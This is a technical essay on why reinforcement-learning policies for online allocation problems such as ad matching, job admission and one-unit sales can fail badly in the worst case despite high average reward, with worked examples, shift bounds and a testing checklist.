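# Worst-case failure of reinforcement-learning policies in online decision problems

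## Online decisions, learned policies and how each is scored

In an online problem, requests arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker must settle each one irrevocably before seeing the next. Cloud platforms, advertising exchanges and shops with limited stock all face such problems. For more than three decades, researchers have designed algorithms for them by hand, often with a proof of the worst result the algorithm can produce. Reinforcement learning, which fits a program's behaviour by trial and reward, is a newer source of decision rules. These learned rules often earn more on average than hand-designed ones, but they come without such a proof and can do very badly on requests unlike those in their training data.

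Advertising is a much-studied case. An exchange has a fixed list of advertisers, each of whom has bought a certain number of page views. The views arrive one by one, and each is worth a different amount to each advertiser. The exchange sees these amounts only when the view arrives, and must assign it immediately. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (Fahrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a matching problem on a graph, with advertisers on one side and views on the other. Each line (or "edge") between an advertiser and a view has a weight equal to the value of that assignment. The problem is difficult because a low-value view can use up capacity that a much more valuable one would need later.

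Admitting jobs to servers has the same structure. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (Niazadeh and Udwani, 2026), a tutorial, opens with a cloud platform that assigns computing capacity to jobs without knowing what workload comes next. The platform cannot reverse a decision to admit or reject a job. One difference from advertising is that a server becomes free again when its job ends, and the platform may not know in advance when that will be.

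In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin of capacity 1 before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Suppose two items of size 0.4 arrive. Whether the packer puts them together or apart, it may use more bins than necessary, depending on what follows. If it puts them together and two items of size 0.6 follow, it uses three bins when two would have been enough. If it puts them in separate bins and nothing follows, it uses two bins when one would have been enough.

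In all three cases, an *instance* is one complete sequence of requests, and a *policy* is a rule that maps the requests received so far to the next decision.

### How reinforcement learning fits a policy

Alomrani, Moravej and Khalil (2021), in *Deep Policies for Online Bipartite Matching*, trained matching policies in a way typical of the field. The training program draws an instance at random from a probability distribution, the *training distribution*, in practice by sampling from past records or from a generator. At each arrival, a neural network receives the weights of the new edges, in some versions with a summary of the instance so far, and returns a probability for each possible match and for skipping the arrival. The program draws a decision from these probabilities. When the instance ends, it adds up the weights of the matches to get the total reward. A standard training algorithm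 called REINFORCE then adjusts the network's parameters to make the instance's decisions more probable if the total reward was above a running average and less probable if it was below. Over many instances, this raises the mean total reward, E[R(θ, I)], where θ stands for the parameters and I for an instance from the training distribution.

Alomrani and his co-authors used averages after training as well, both to choose among candidate networks on a validation set and to report the final results on test instances. Their method's matchings were 3–10% better on average than the baselines across synthetic and real data. Among other things, the networks learned when to skip a mediocre match early on, which a greedy rule (take the heaviest available edge) never does. They also state that their framework carries no theoretical *performance guarantee*, which is a proved bound on the result that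 holds for every allowed instance. Nothing in the procedure above would produce such a bound.

### The offline optimum and the competitive ratio

Alomrani and colleagues illustrate their set-up with a small graph of three fixed items and three arrivals, on which their example policy collects a total weight of 18 and the greedy rule collects 7. The standard benchmark is the *offline optimum*, the best result attainable on an instance by someone who knows the whole sequence in advance. Here it is 22, so the policy's *performance gap* is 22 − 18 = 4. Its ratio to the optimum is 0.82, against 0.32 for greedy. Nobody can reliably attain the offline optimum in live use, but a tester can compute it afterwards from the recorded sequence, as Alomrani and colleagues did with integer programming.

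The *competitive ratio* of an online algorithm is the worst such ratio over all allowed instances. In the notation of Niazadeh and Udwani, slightly simplified, for an algorithm A:

CR(A) = inf over I of E[A(I)] / OPT(I)

The expectation covers the algorithm's own random choices, if it makes any, and "inf" is the largest number that no instance falls below. For rewards, the competitive ratio lies between 0 and 1, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the algorithm collects at least half of the optimum on every allowed instance. For costs, the ratio is 1 or more. The packer above has a ratio of at least 3/2, because one of the two futures always produces a ratio that high. Conventions vary. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), puts the optimum in the numerator for rewards, so "10-competitive" in one paper and "0.1-competitive" in another can be the same guarantee.

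A small sale problem shows how to prove a guarantee of this sort. A seller has one unit of a good. Offers between 1 and 100 arrive one at a time, the seller takes or refuses each on the spot, and an unsold unit is worth 1 at the end. The offline optimum is the highest offer. Suppose the seller accepts the first offer of 10 or more. If such an offer comes, the seller earns at least 10 and the optimum is at most 100, so the ratio of earnings to optimum is at least 1/10. If none comes, the seller is left with 1, but every offer was below 10, so the ratio is above 1/10. The seller therefore earns at least a tenth of the optimum on every sequence of offers.

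The number 10 follows from the range of possible prices. Let L be the lowest possible price and U the highest, and let the seller accept the first offer of at least p, the *reservation price*. The rule guarantees a fraction p/U of the best available price if some offer reaches p, and L/p if none does. Raising p increases the first fraction and decreases the second, so the best choice is p = √(LU), which makes both equal to √(L/U). El-Yaniv and co-authors derived this rule, and *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) restates it with the ratio inverted, as √(U/L). No deterministic rule has a better worst-case ratio. Suppose the first offer is 10. If the seller accepts it, an offer of 100 follows; if the seller refuses, no more offers come. In both cases the seller gets a tenth of what was available.

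Two features of this example recur in harder problems. First, the guarantee requires knowing only the two limits, not how offers arise, but it fails if an offer falls outside them. If an offer of 400 arrives, for example, the same seller may end up with a fortieth of the optimum. Second, the rule is cautious. A seller who fitted the reservation price to past sales would usually choose a different one, with a higher mean and a weaker worst-case guarantee.

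### What a tester has to fix

A policy's worst case is well defined only once one specifies which inputs are allowed, how to measure the policy's shortfall, what the adversary may know, and which benchmark to compare the policy against.

A tester may allow every valid input, only inputs whose values stay within the range of the training data, or only inputs close to the training data by some measure of distance. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) used all three options. Its main targets were two systems built on large language models. They received the whole problem at once rather than online, and were not trained by reinforcement learning, but the results still show the effect of the choice of inputs. One system, which splits traffic demands over the links of a network, was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out data. With all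 traffic allowed, a search found an input on which it fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When the researchers capped each demand at the largest one in the training data, and total demand at the largest total there, the worst shortfall they found was about 15%. For the other system, which allots processors to jobs, they allowed only inputs near the training data. The search still found a shortfall of more than 100 units of throughput, compared with a maximum of 4 on the ordinary test set.

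No one of these sets is best in every case. The unrestricted set may contain sequences that no operator will ever meet, so failures on those are easy to dismiss. Limiting the range keeps each number familiar but allows new combinations, which seems a sensible default for an operator whose traffic is roughly stable. Failures on sequences close to the training data are the hardest to dismiss, but a pass on them means little once demand has changed.

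One can also restrict how requests arise instead of what values they take. In AdWords, a version of the advertising problem with budgets, no algorithm can have a competitive ratio above 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, over all instances. Devanur, Jain and colleagues (2019) show in *Near Optimal Online Algorithms and Fast Approximation Algorithms for Resource Allocation Problems* that if requests come independently from one fixed distribution, even an unknown one, the attainable ratio approaches 1 as each request becomes small relative to the budgets. They also treat a middle case, in which an opponent may change the distribution at each step, much as real traffic differs between morning and evening. With no limit on the opponent, they had to lower the benchmark to the best profit obtainable under the worst of the distributions used. Microsoft has used these algorithms in its display-advertising system,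 where Devanur, Jain and colleagues report a revenue gain of about 10%.

A ratio and a difference can rank the same failures in opposite orders. Suppose a policy earns 1 where the optimum is 2, and 900 where the optimum is 1,000. The small instance is worse by ratio (0.5 against 0.9), and the large one is worse by difference (a gap of 100 against 1). An operator who bears the lost revenue cares about the difference, while someone who owes each customer a fair share of what was possible cares more about the ratio. The result also depends on how the ratios are averaged. In this example, the mean of the two ratios is 0.70, while total earnings divided by total optimum is 0.90. Alomrani and colleagues report the mean of ratios, and *The Power of Multiple Choices in Online Stochastic Matching* (2022) divides one expected total by another. Figures of these two kinds should not be compared directly.

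A policy can be scored by a low percentile of its ratio. The first percentile over 10,000 test instances is the value that the worst 100 fall at or below. It varies less between test sets than the lowest ratio does, which makes it convenient for comparing policies. But a percentile depends on a distribution of instances, and it misses any failure rarer than its cut-off. The lowest ratio in a finite test set, the *empirical worst ratio*, is never below the true competitive ratio and may be above it, because the test set may not include the worst instances. For algorithms that make random choices, *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* studies a version of the competitive ratio that gives more weight to unlucky draws than the mean does.

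The choice of measure can also change which of two rules looks better. *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search* (2011) takes the same one-unit sale and compares reservation prices under several measures besides the competitive ratio. It criticizes most of these alternatives for having begun as repairs to competitive analysis for one particular problem. A similar concern applies to picking a measure after seeing the results.

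Worst-case analysis assumes that an adversary picks the requests. The adversary may have to fix the whole sequence in advance, or may see each decision before choosing the next request. These cases are equivalent for a deterministic policy, because an adversary who knows the policy can work out every decision beforehand. They differ if the policy is randomized. In the one-unit sale, a seller who draws the reservation price at random from a well-chosen distribution can guarantee an average of 1/r of the optimum, where r solves (r − 1)·eʳ = U/L − 1. For prices between 1 and 100, r ≈ 3.6, so the guarantee rises from 0.10 to about 0.28. This higher guarantee holds only against a sequence fixed in advance. An adversary who reacts can offer 10, then send 100 if the seller accepts or nothing if the seller declines, which limits the seller to a tenth of the optimum whatever reservation price was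 drawn.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can be deterministic or randomized. The trained network returns a probability for each action. If the operator always takes the most probable action, the policy is deterministic and does badly every time a bad request sequence is replayed. If the operator samples from the probabilities, the policy is randomized, so a tester needs repeated runs on each instance. The tester should also state whether the requests could respond to the policy's decisions, as a rival bidder's could but recorded traffic could not.

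The offline optimum is the natural benchmark, but it must be defined carefully when outcomes are partly random. An exchange that earns money only if a user clicks should not be compared with an optimum based on advance knowledge of every click. For such problems, Niazadeh and Udwani therefore use an optimum that is given the full list of requests and the probability of each success, but each outcome is revealed only after it commits to the attempt.

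The alternative is to compare the policy with an *expert algorithm*, a hand-designed online algorithm that serves as a benchmark or a fallback. Li, Yang and Ren (2023), in *Learning for Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching with Robustness Guarantees*, suggest viewing the expert as the solution currently in use, and their method guarantees at least a chosen fraction of the expert's reward on every instance. Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025), in *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, use several experts. They train a policy that decides how much weight to give each of a set of simple matching rules in each state, and they score it by regret, the difference in value between the best such mixture and the policy, summed over the rounds of learning. They prove that the average regret shrinks as the number of rounds grows, down to a remainder that depends on the error in their value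 estimates. The result concerns expected reward in one fixed random environment, so it does not bound the loss on a single unlucky sequence.

### A problem in which every algorithm has a ratio of 0

The offline optimum is useless as a standard of failure for some problems, including the advertising problem from the start of this section. Fahrbach and colleagues give a short proof that no algorithm has a competitive ratio above 0 if each assignment permanently uses up the advertiser's room. Suppose one advertiser has room for one view, and two views arrive. The first is worth 1. The second is worth 0 in one instance and W in the other, where W can be arbitrarily large. The two instances look identical when the first view arrives. If the algorithm declines that view, it earns nothing in the instance where the second is worth 0, so its ratio is 0. If it accepts, it earns 1 in the instance where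 it could have earned W, and its ratio of 1/W can be arbitrarily close to 0.

Randomizing does not guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum, even though a coin flip secures about half of it in each of these two instances. Suppose up to n views arrive, worth 1, W, W² and so on, and the adversary can stop the sequence at any point. The algorithm can accept only one view, so its probabilities of accepting each view add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/n or less. If the sequence stops at that view, the expected reward is at most about 1/n + 1/W of the optimum, which approaches zero as n and W grow.

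This is the one-unit sale without its price limits. With those limits, the ratio was √(L/U), which goes to 0 as the highest price grows without bound. Li and colleagues list a positive minimum weight and a random order of arrival among the assumptions researchers add to get a ratio above 0. Another remedy is to change the problem to allow *free disposal*, which means an advertiser may receive more views than it paid for but only the most valuable ones count, so an early poor assignment no longer blocks a good one. Advertisers have little reason to object to extra views, but a platform that has promised a server to a job usually cannot take it back as easily.

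The attainable ratio varies considerably with these assumptions. *Online Matching Meets Sampling Without Replacement* (2024) lists several known values, and *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55* (2026) gives the latest worst-case result for free disposal.

| Can a better view displace an earlier one? | Allowed inputs | Competitive ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | every instance | 0 for every algorithm | Fahrbach and colleagues |
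| No | any weights, arrivals in random order | 1/e ≈ 0.37, the best possible | *Online Matching Meets Sampling Without Replacement* |
| No | arrivals drawn from a known distribution | no algorithm above 0.703 | *The Power of Multiple Choices in Online Stochastic Matching* |
| Yes | every instance | 0.5 for greedy; 0.5086 in 2020; above 0.55 in 2026 | Fahrbach and colleagues; *Online Edge-Weighted Matching Beyond 0.55* |

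The zero in the top row applies to every algorithm, including the best. If a tester allows every instance of this problem and finds one where a learned policy earns 0.001 of the offline optimum, the tester has learned nothing about the policy, because some sequence would do the same to any other algorithm. It would be more useful to find a sequence where an expert algorithm earns 500 and the policy earns 1. However, comparing with an expert can make a policy's bad result look acceptable when the expert does equally badly. A tester who can compute the offline optimum should therefore record it next to the expert's result, and count as a failure of the policy only what the expert would have avoided.

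## Why a high average reward leaves the worst case unbounded

Training raises a policy's average reward over the training distribution. A high average limits how often the policy can do badly on instances from that distribution, but not how badly it can do on any one of them. It also implies nothing about instances that never appeared in training. A hand calculation for the one-unit sale shows this.

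### A learned rule for the one-unit sale

As before, offers lie between 1 and 100, and an unsold unit is worth 1. The seller's records contain two types of day. On type A days, the offers are 20 and then 90. On type B days, the only offer is 20. The seller must therefore accept or reject the offer of 20 without knowing which type of day it is.

If 99% of the training days are type A, the rule with the highest average refuses 20 and waits for 90. It earns 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 1 = 89.11 a day. The reservation price of 10 guarantees a tenth of the best offer on every sequence, but it accepts the 20 and earns only 20 a day.

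On type B days the learned rule earns 1 when 20 was available, a ratio of 0.05. More data or a larger network would not remove this failure, because it is part of the best solution to the training problem. Any rule that takes the 20 on type B days also takes it on type A days, where doing so gives up 70.

The learned rule would still earn more on average than the cautious rule if type A days fell from 99% to 22% of the total. If p is the share of type A days, the learned rule earns an average of 90p + (1 − p), which equals the cautious rule's average of 20 when p = 19/89, or about 21%.

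A much smaller change of another kind can reduce average earnings from 89.11 to 1. Suppose the second offer on type A days falls by about 1%, from 90 to 89. If training has produced a reservation price of exactly 90, the seller now refuses both offers and earns 1 on those days instead of the best offer of 89, a ratio of 0.011.

Li and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can perform arbitrarily poorly" in online matching. A policy performs arbitrarily poorly if its competitive ratio is 0, meaning that for every fraction c above 0, it earns less than c times the offline optimum on some allowed instance. No rule for the sale above is this bad, because every rule earns at least 1 and the optimum is at most 100.

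If an unsold unit is instead worth 0, the learned rule earns nothing whenever the best offer is below 90, so its competitive ratio is 0. The reservation price of 10 now has a ratio of 0 as well, since it earns nothing when the best offer is 9. But a seller who accepts the first offer still gets at least a hundredth of the optimum. The learned rule's ratio of 0 is therefore a defect of the rule, unlike the ratio of 0 in the matching problem without free disposal, where no algorithm can do better. The performance gap in the sale still never exceeds 100, so a policy can be arbitrarily bad by ratio while its operator loses only a limited amount.

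### Rare instances and finite samples

The bad days do affect training. When the network refuses the offer of 20 half the time, the running average is about 54.6. Refusing on a type A day earns 90, which is 35.4 above the average, so REINFORCE makes refusal more probable. Refusing on a type B day earns 1, which is 53.6 below the average, so REINFORCE makes refusal less probable, and by a larger step. But type A days are 99 times as common, so on balance training makes refusal more probable.

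A good average does limit how often large gaps can occur. By Markov's inequality, if the mean performance gap is g, then the share of instances with a gap of t or more is at most g/t. The learned rule's mean gap is 0.01 × 19 = 0.19, so a gap of 19 or more can occur on at most 1% of training days. It occurs on exactly 1%, so no tighter bound can be derived from the mean alone.

The inequality is of little help for rarer failures. A failure that lowers earnings by 99 on one day in 10,000 adds 0.0099 to the mean gap. The learned rule's earnings vary so much from day to day that an average over 1,000 test days has a standard error of about 0.28. A tester who looks only at that average cannot detect the failure.

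The argument so far assumes that each type of day is as frequent in the training data as it is in reality. In practice the data are a finite sample, and a type of day that occurs 1% of the time is absent from 100 training days with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The seller needs 299 days of records for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Real traffic probably has many rare types. If there are 50 types that each occur once in 1,000 days, about 18 of them on average will be missing from 1,000 days of records. Drawing more days from a simulator helps only with the types that its designer included.

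A policy can also accept an offer too early because its past data lack a rare day. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) gives an example with two offers. The first is always 1. The second is enormous with probability 1/n and otherwise 0. The seller looks at one past day and sets the reservation price at a fixed fraction, less than 1, of that day's highest offer. If the past day had no enormous offer, the reservation price is below 1, so the seller takes the first offer and stops. The seller gets the enormous offer only if it came on the past day and comes again today, which has probability 1/n². On average the seller earns about 1/n of the expected best offer, or 1% for n = 100.

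How much data is enough depends on what one assumes about the requests. In a common model, n offers come independently from one distribution. The best rule earns at least 0.745 of the expected highest offer if it knows the distribution, but only 1/e, about 0.37, if it does not. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) summarizes earlier work showing that a seller can get within ε of 0.745 from roughly n/ε past offers, ignoring logarithmic factors. One day of records holds n offers, so about 1/ε days would be enough. This estimate requires every offer within a day to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Type A and type B days violate this assumption, as does any traffic with bursts or trends. If requests within a day depend on one another in unknown ways, a day of records is one observation rather than n.

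Simple rules may also suffer less from a poor sample. *Distributional Analysis* (2020) compares a single fixed threshold, which has one parameter, with the optimal stopping rule, which has n. The threshold earns less when the assumed distributions are correct, but the chapter suggests, as intuition rather than a theorem, that it is less prone to overfit them. This argument seems to apply more strongly to a network with many thousands of parameters.

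### States that training never reached

In the sale, every reservation price above 20 and up to 90 produces the same decisions on type A and type B days, and therefore the same average of 89.11. The training data gives no basis for choosing among these prices. But if the second offer falls to 89, a reservation price of 21 earns 89 and a reservation price of 90 earns 1. Over all allowed sequences, the competitive ratio is about 0.048 for a reservation price of 21 and 0.011 for 90.

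A neural network does not have to use a threshold at all, so it could accept 90 and refuse 95 without losing any reward in training. REINFORCE computes its updates from decisions in states that the policy visited. Because all states share the same parameters, those updates also change the network's output in unvisited states, where training provides no reward to correct a bad decision. The output there may be sensible, and often is if the state resembles a familiar one, but the training average is not evidence either way.

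In the theory of policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, this lack of coverage is measured by what *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the distribution mismatch coefficient. The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all states, between how often a target policy (usually the best one) visits a state and the probability that training starts there. Many convergence results for these methods depend on it. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that such a mismatch is finite only if the training distribution gives positive probability to every state that the target distribution can reach.

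One remedy is to start training from all states with equal probability, which limits the mismatch to at most the number of states. But allocation problems have an enormous number of states. An exchange with 20 advertisers, each with room for 0 to 10 more views, has 11²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁰) combinations of remaining room, without counting any information about the views themselves. The convergence results also concern expected reward in one fixed environment, so even with perfect coverage, training would move towards the rule with the best average reward. In the sale, that is the rule that earns 1 on type B days.

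### Lost capacity and compounding errors

In online allocation, a poor decision is unusually harmful because the policy cannot reverse it. The seller who refuses 20 on a type B day has held capacity for an offer that never comes. The opposite mistake, using capacity too early on a low-value request, at first puts the policy ahead of an expert algorithm that held the capacity back. Li and colleagues stress that such a lead can be temporary, so a high running total does not show that the policy is safe.

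The damage from one decision depends on how much of the capacity it uses. In *Online Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) study problems in which capacity refills during the sequence, as when solar panels recharge a battery. They prove a competitive ratio for a hand-designed algorithm even when an adversary controls the refills. The guarantee holds only in the limit of long sequences, with an initial budget that grows in proportion to their length, so each decision matters less as the sequence gets longer.

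A mistake can also lead to further mistakes. The best-known analysis of this concerns imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's decisions from recorded examples, without any reward. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can compound because each decision influences the states that the network meets later. For example, a network might copy an expert's rule for admitting jobs to servers. If it wrongly admits a job, a server that the expert would have kept free becomes busy. The resulting pattern of busy and free servers may not appear in the expert's records, so the network's next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

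Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as follows. Let T be the number of decisions, let each cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the network departs from the expert in states that the expert visits. Then

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be at most Tε = 0.1. For T = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound is 1,000, which is the highest possible cost, so it no longer rules anything out.

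*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why the extra loss grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions, T. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the network never recovers, it incurs a loss of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected extra loss of about 4.9 for the numbers above. With 200 decisions instead of 100, it rises to about 18.8, nearly four times as much.

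Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, so in some problems the shortfall does grow this fast. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the choice of training loss can prevent such growth. They assume a deterministic expert, a policy class that contains it, and one set of parameters for all time steps. If the network then minimizes the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving the expert's action a low probability, its shortfall grows at most linearly with the number of decisions. If the total reward has a fixed range, the bound does not grow with the number of decisions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not increase with the number of decisions.

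These results apply only partly to reinforcement learning. A policy trained by reward learns from the states that its own decisions produce, so its average reward already reflects any compounding of errors, as long as requests keep coming from the training distribution. A second bound from Ross and colleagues suits this case better. If ε is the error rate in the policy's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if u is 1. If one wrong action can ruin every later step, u can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. Allocation problems are closer to the second case when capacity is scarce and allocations are permanent, since even an expert cannot sell a unit that is already gone.

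Both bounds concern expected cost and compare the policy with an expert in one fixed environment, so neither applies when the requests change after a policy has been trained by reinforcement learning. It is still plausible that compounding errors take such a policy from a slightly unfamiliar state to a very unfamiliar one, but these theorems do not bound how fast that happens.

### How much a given shift can cost

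If one knows how the distribution has changed, the old average does yield a bound. Let Q(x) be the probability of instance x in training and P(x) its probability in use, and let the loss on each instance be the performance gap, which is never negative. Then

mean loss under P ≤ (largest value of P(x)/Q(x)) × (mean loss under Q)

To prove the bound, we can write the mean loss under P, which is the sum of P(x) × loss(x), as the sum of (P(x)/Q(x)) × Q(x) × loss(x). Replacing each ratio with the largest one cannot decrease the sum. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) prove a family of such bounds in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, and this one is the limiting case.

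In the sale, the learned rule loses nothing on type A days and 19 on type B days. Type B days make up 1% of training, so the mean training loss is 0.19. If their share rises to 90%, it grows by a factor of 90, and the bound on the mean loss is 90 × 0.19 = 17.1. The true mean loss is also 0.90 × 19 = 17.1. The bound is exact here because the whole loss falls on the type of day whose share grew most. It is loose for a shift towards type A days. If every day becomes type A, the bound is about 0.192 and the true loss is 0.

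For a type of day absent from training, Q(x) is 0, so the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss. This happens when the second offer falls to 89. An operator who can keep new types to 1% of days can still conclude that they add at most 0.99 to the mean loss, since the loss on each such day is at most 99. But this limit follows from the range of prices and does not depend on training.

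The largest ratio can also exaggerate. Imagine a type of day that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand while everything else stays almost the same. The largest ratio is about 1,000, and the bound is 190, more than the seller could possibly lose. Another member of Mansour and colleagues' family avoids this:

mean loss under P ≤ √(d₂ × M × mean loss under Q)

Here M is the largest possible loss, and d₂ is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over instances drawn from P. In this example d₂ is about 2 and M is 99, so the bound is about 6.1. The true mean loss is below 0.3, so even this version is far from exact.

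No general bound can be much better, because the worst shift of a given size comes close to this one. Mansour and colleagues prove this for a fixed rule that is either right or wrong on each input. They multiply the probability of every input the rule gets wrong by the same factor and reduce the other probabilities to compensate. A rule that fails on 1% of inputs can thus fail on 20% after a shift that makes no input more than 20 times as likely. The result assumes that someone chooses the shift knowing where the rule fails. A competitor or a fraudster might do this, but ordinary changes in demand need not be as harmful.

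The bound has another weakness in online problems, where each x is a whole sequence of requests. If every request in a sequence of 100 becomes 1.1 times as likely, the sequence becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. A change too small to notice in any single request can therefore make the bound on the loss per instance useless.

### Lower bounds for decisions under shift

Results on optimal stopping, the general name for problems like the one-unit sale, show that this sensitivity is not just an artefact of the bound. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* and *Prophet and Secretary at the Same Time* (Kehne and Kesselheim, 2025) independently study a seller who receives n independent offers and a possibly wrong estimate of their distribution. Both papers measure performance by the ratio of the expected price obtained to the expected highest offer, with both expectations taken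 over the true distribution. In terms taken from research on algorithms with predictions, *consistency* is the ratio guaranteed when the estimate is correct, and *robustness* is the ratio guaranteed however wrong it is.

The rule that is best for a correctly known distribution has a consistency of 0.745 and a robustness of 0. For example, a seller who expects offers of up to 10 will accept an early 9 and usually miss a later offer of 10,000. The cautious alternative refuses the first 37% of offers and then takes the first one that beats all earlier ones. Its consistency and robustness are both 0.37.

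Kehne and Kesselheim prove that no rule can achieve both the best consistency and the best robustness. They start from a distribution on which a ratio of 0.745 is barely attainable, so a rule that attains it must usually accept a high offer that comes very early. They then make high offers much more frequent, so the rule almost always stops early, and add extremely high offers at a low rate, so stopping early usually misses them. The seller cannot detect the change in time because the first high offer looks the same under both distributions.

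Robustness falls to zero when a seller pursues only the average reward, but they can make good use of an estimate without going that far. By Kehne and Kesselheim's formula, a rule with a robustness of 0.2 can still have a consistency of about 0.66.

Kehne and Kesselheim show that a small error in the estimate can do a lot of harm. For every stopping rule, they construct a true distribution and an estimate that differ by an amount of order 1/n, yet the rule gets hardly more than 1/e of the expected highest offer. Their estimate puts every offer at 0, when in truth a small number of offers per sequence, on average, are positive and carry all the value. The estimate is therefore no help in deciding which offer to accept, even though it is right about nearly all of them.

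This result depends on measuring performance as a ratio and on offers that can be arbitrarily large. For offers between 0 and 1, with loss measured as a difference, earlier work by Dütting and Kesselheim gives guarantees that weaken gradually as the error in the estimate and the number of offers grow. An operator with a firm cap on the value of each request is therefore better off than the 1/e figure implies.

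*Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) examines the practice of choosing whatever decision did best on average over past data. None of its three problems involves reinforcement learning, and only one is online in its usual form, but the principle of choosing by average is the same. In the newsvendor problem, a shop decides how much stock to order before it knows demand. In the pricing problem, a seller posts one price to a customer whose valuation is unknown. In ski rental, someone on a trip of unknown length decides each day whether to keep renting skis or buy them. The table gives the worst-case shortfall against a decision-maker who knows the future distribution. It shows growth rates without constant factors, for unlimited past data. M is the largest possible demand, valuation or trip length.

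| Problem | How past data may differ from the future | Decision with the best past average | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | a share ε of the data is arbitrarily wrong | Mε | Mε |
| Newsvendor | every data point is off by about ε | ε | ε |
| Pricing | a share ε of the data is arbitrarily wrong | Mε | Mε |
| Pricing | every data point is off by about ε | at least M | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | a share ε of the data is arbitrarily wrong | Mε | ε, up to logarithmic factors |
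| Ski rental | every data point is off by about ε | a constant, however small ε is | √ε |

In the newsvendor problem, choosing the order size with the best past average performs within a constant factor of the best possible method, because a slightly wrong order size costs only slightly more. In pricing, the same approach can fail completely. If all past customers would have paid exactly 50, the price with the best past average is 50, and nobody buys when later customers will pay only 49.9. The reservation price of 90 fails in the same way when the offer is 89. Besbes and colleagues analyse the remedy of lowering the price by a suitable factor, which gives up a little revenue when later customers do match the past data.

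In ski rental, if no past trip was long, renting every day has the lowest average cost on past trips. If a small share ε of future trips lasts M days, the skier overpays by about Mε on average. A rule that eventually buys skis avoids most of this cost. The table assumes unlimited data, so collecting more records would not close the gap between its last two columns.

Outside decision problems, *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives lower bounds on the error of any method that estimates an unknown function when the training and test inputs follow different distributions. It assumes that the function stays the same and has limited roughness, and that the two distributions are related closely enough for some transfer to be possible. Such results explain why prediction gets harder under shift, but they do not translate directly into a loss of reward,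 because a small prediction error may leave every decision unchanged or may change one that greatly affects the reward.

### What is proved and what is not

Changing any policy's decisions only in states that training instances never produce leaves its average reward over the training distribution unchanged, but can make its worst case as bad as the problem permits. The average alone therefore cannot give a better worst-case bound than the one that holds for every policy. The same argument applies to instances that training produces very rarely, with a negligible change in the average.

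The lower bounds above show that some unfavourable distribution exists for each rule, or for each rule of a certain type. They do not show that an operator will meet it, or that every learned policy fails badly. Li and colleagues list shifted distributions, generalization errors, finite samples and adversarial inputs as possible causes of arbitrarily bad results, but a particular network may have learned something close to a sound rule. If only type A and type B days can occur, the learned seller's worst ratio is 0.05, which one can verify by checking the two cases.

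A learned rule can have a worst-case guarantee if the guarantee comes from something other than the average reward. Suppose the seller trains as before, but only among reservation prices from 10 to 25. Training will settle on a price above 20, because those prices earn 89.11 a day and the others earn 20. Any price in the range guarantees the seller at least 1/25 of the best offer on every allowed sequence, by the same argument that gave 1/10 for a reservation price of 10. The restriction excludes the reservation price of 90 without reducing earnings on the training days. A network that maps thousands of numbers to a decision has no restriction this simple, so the operator has to look for failures by testing.

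## Testing a policy under changed conditions

A tester cannot run a policy on every allowed instance, but can test it under conditions that differ from training in known ways and measure how much each change worsens its performance. These tests require few resources, and they have revealed weaknesses in several learned rules that had excellent results on their original test sets.

### Changing one condition at a time

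The tester first freezes the policy's parameters. If the policy kept learning during the test, the results would mix how well it handles new conditions with how fast it adapts to them. The tester then runs the policy on new instances from the training distribution as a baseline, followed by instances that differ in one respect.

| Condition | How to change it and little else |
|---|---|
| Volume | Send more or fewer requests for the same capacity |
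| Order | Keep the same requests, but shuffle them or sort them by value |
| Horizon | Lengthen or shorten the sequence and scale the capacity in proportion |
| Problem size | Add or remove advertisers, servers or products, with the same number of requests for each |
| Distribution of values | Multiply every value by a constant, or make extreme values more common |
| Correlation | Let requests come in bursts, while each single request stays as likely as before |

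Correlation between requests is easy to overlook because each request still looks normal on its own. Suppose 100 customers each have a 1/2 probability of requesting a server on a given day, and the platform has 60 servers. If the customers act independently, demand exceeds 60 on about 1.8% of days. If they instead form ten independent groups of ten, in which either everyone requests a server or no one does, demand exceeds 60 on about 17% of days.

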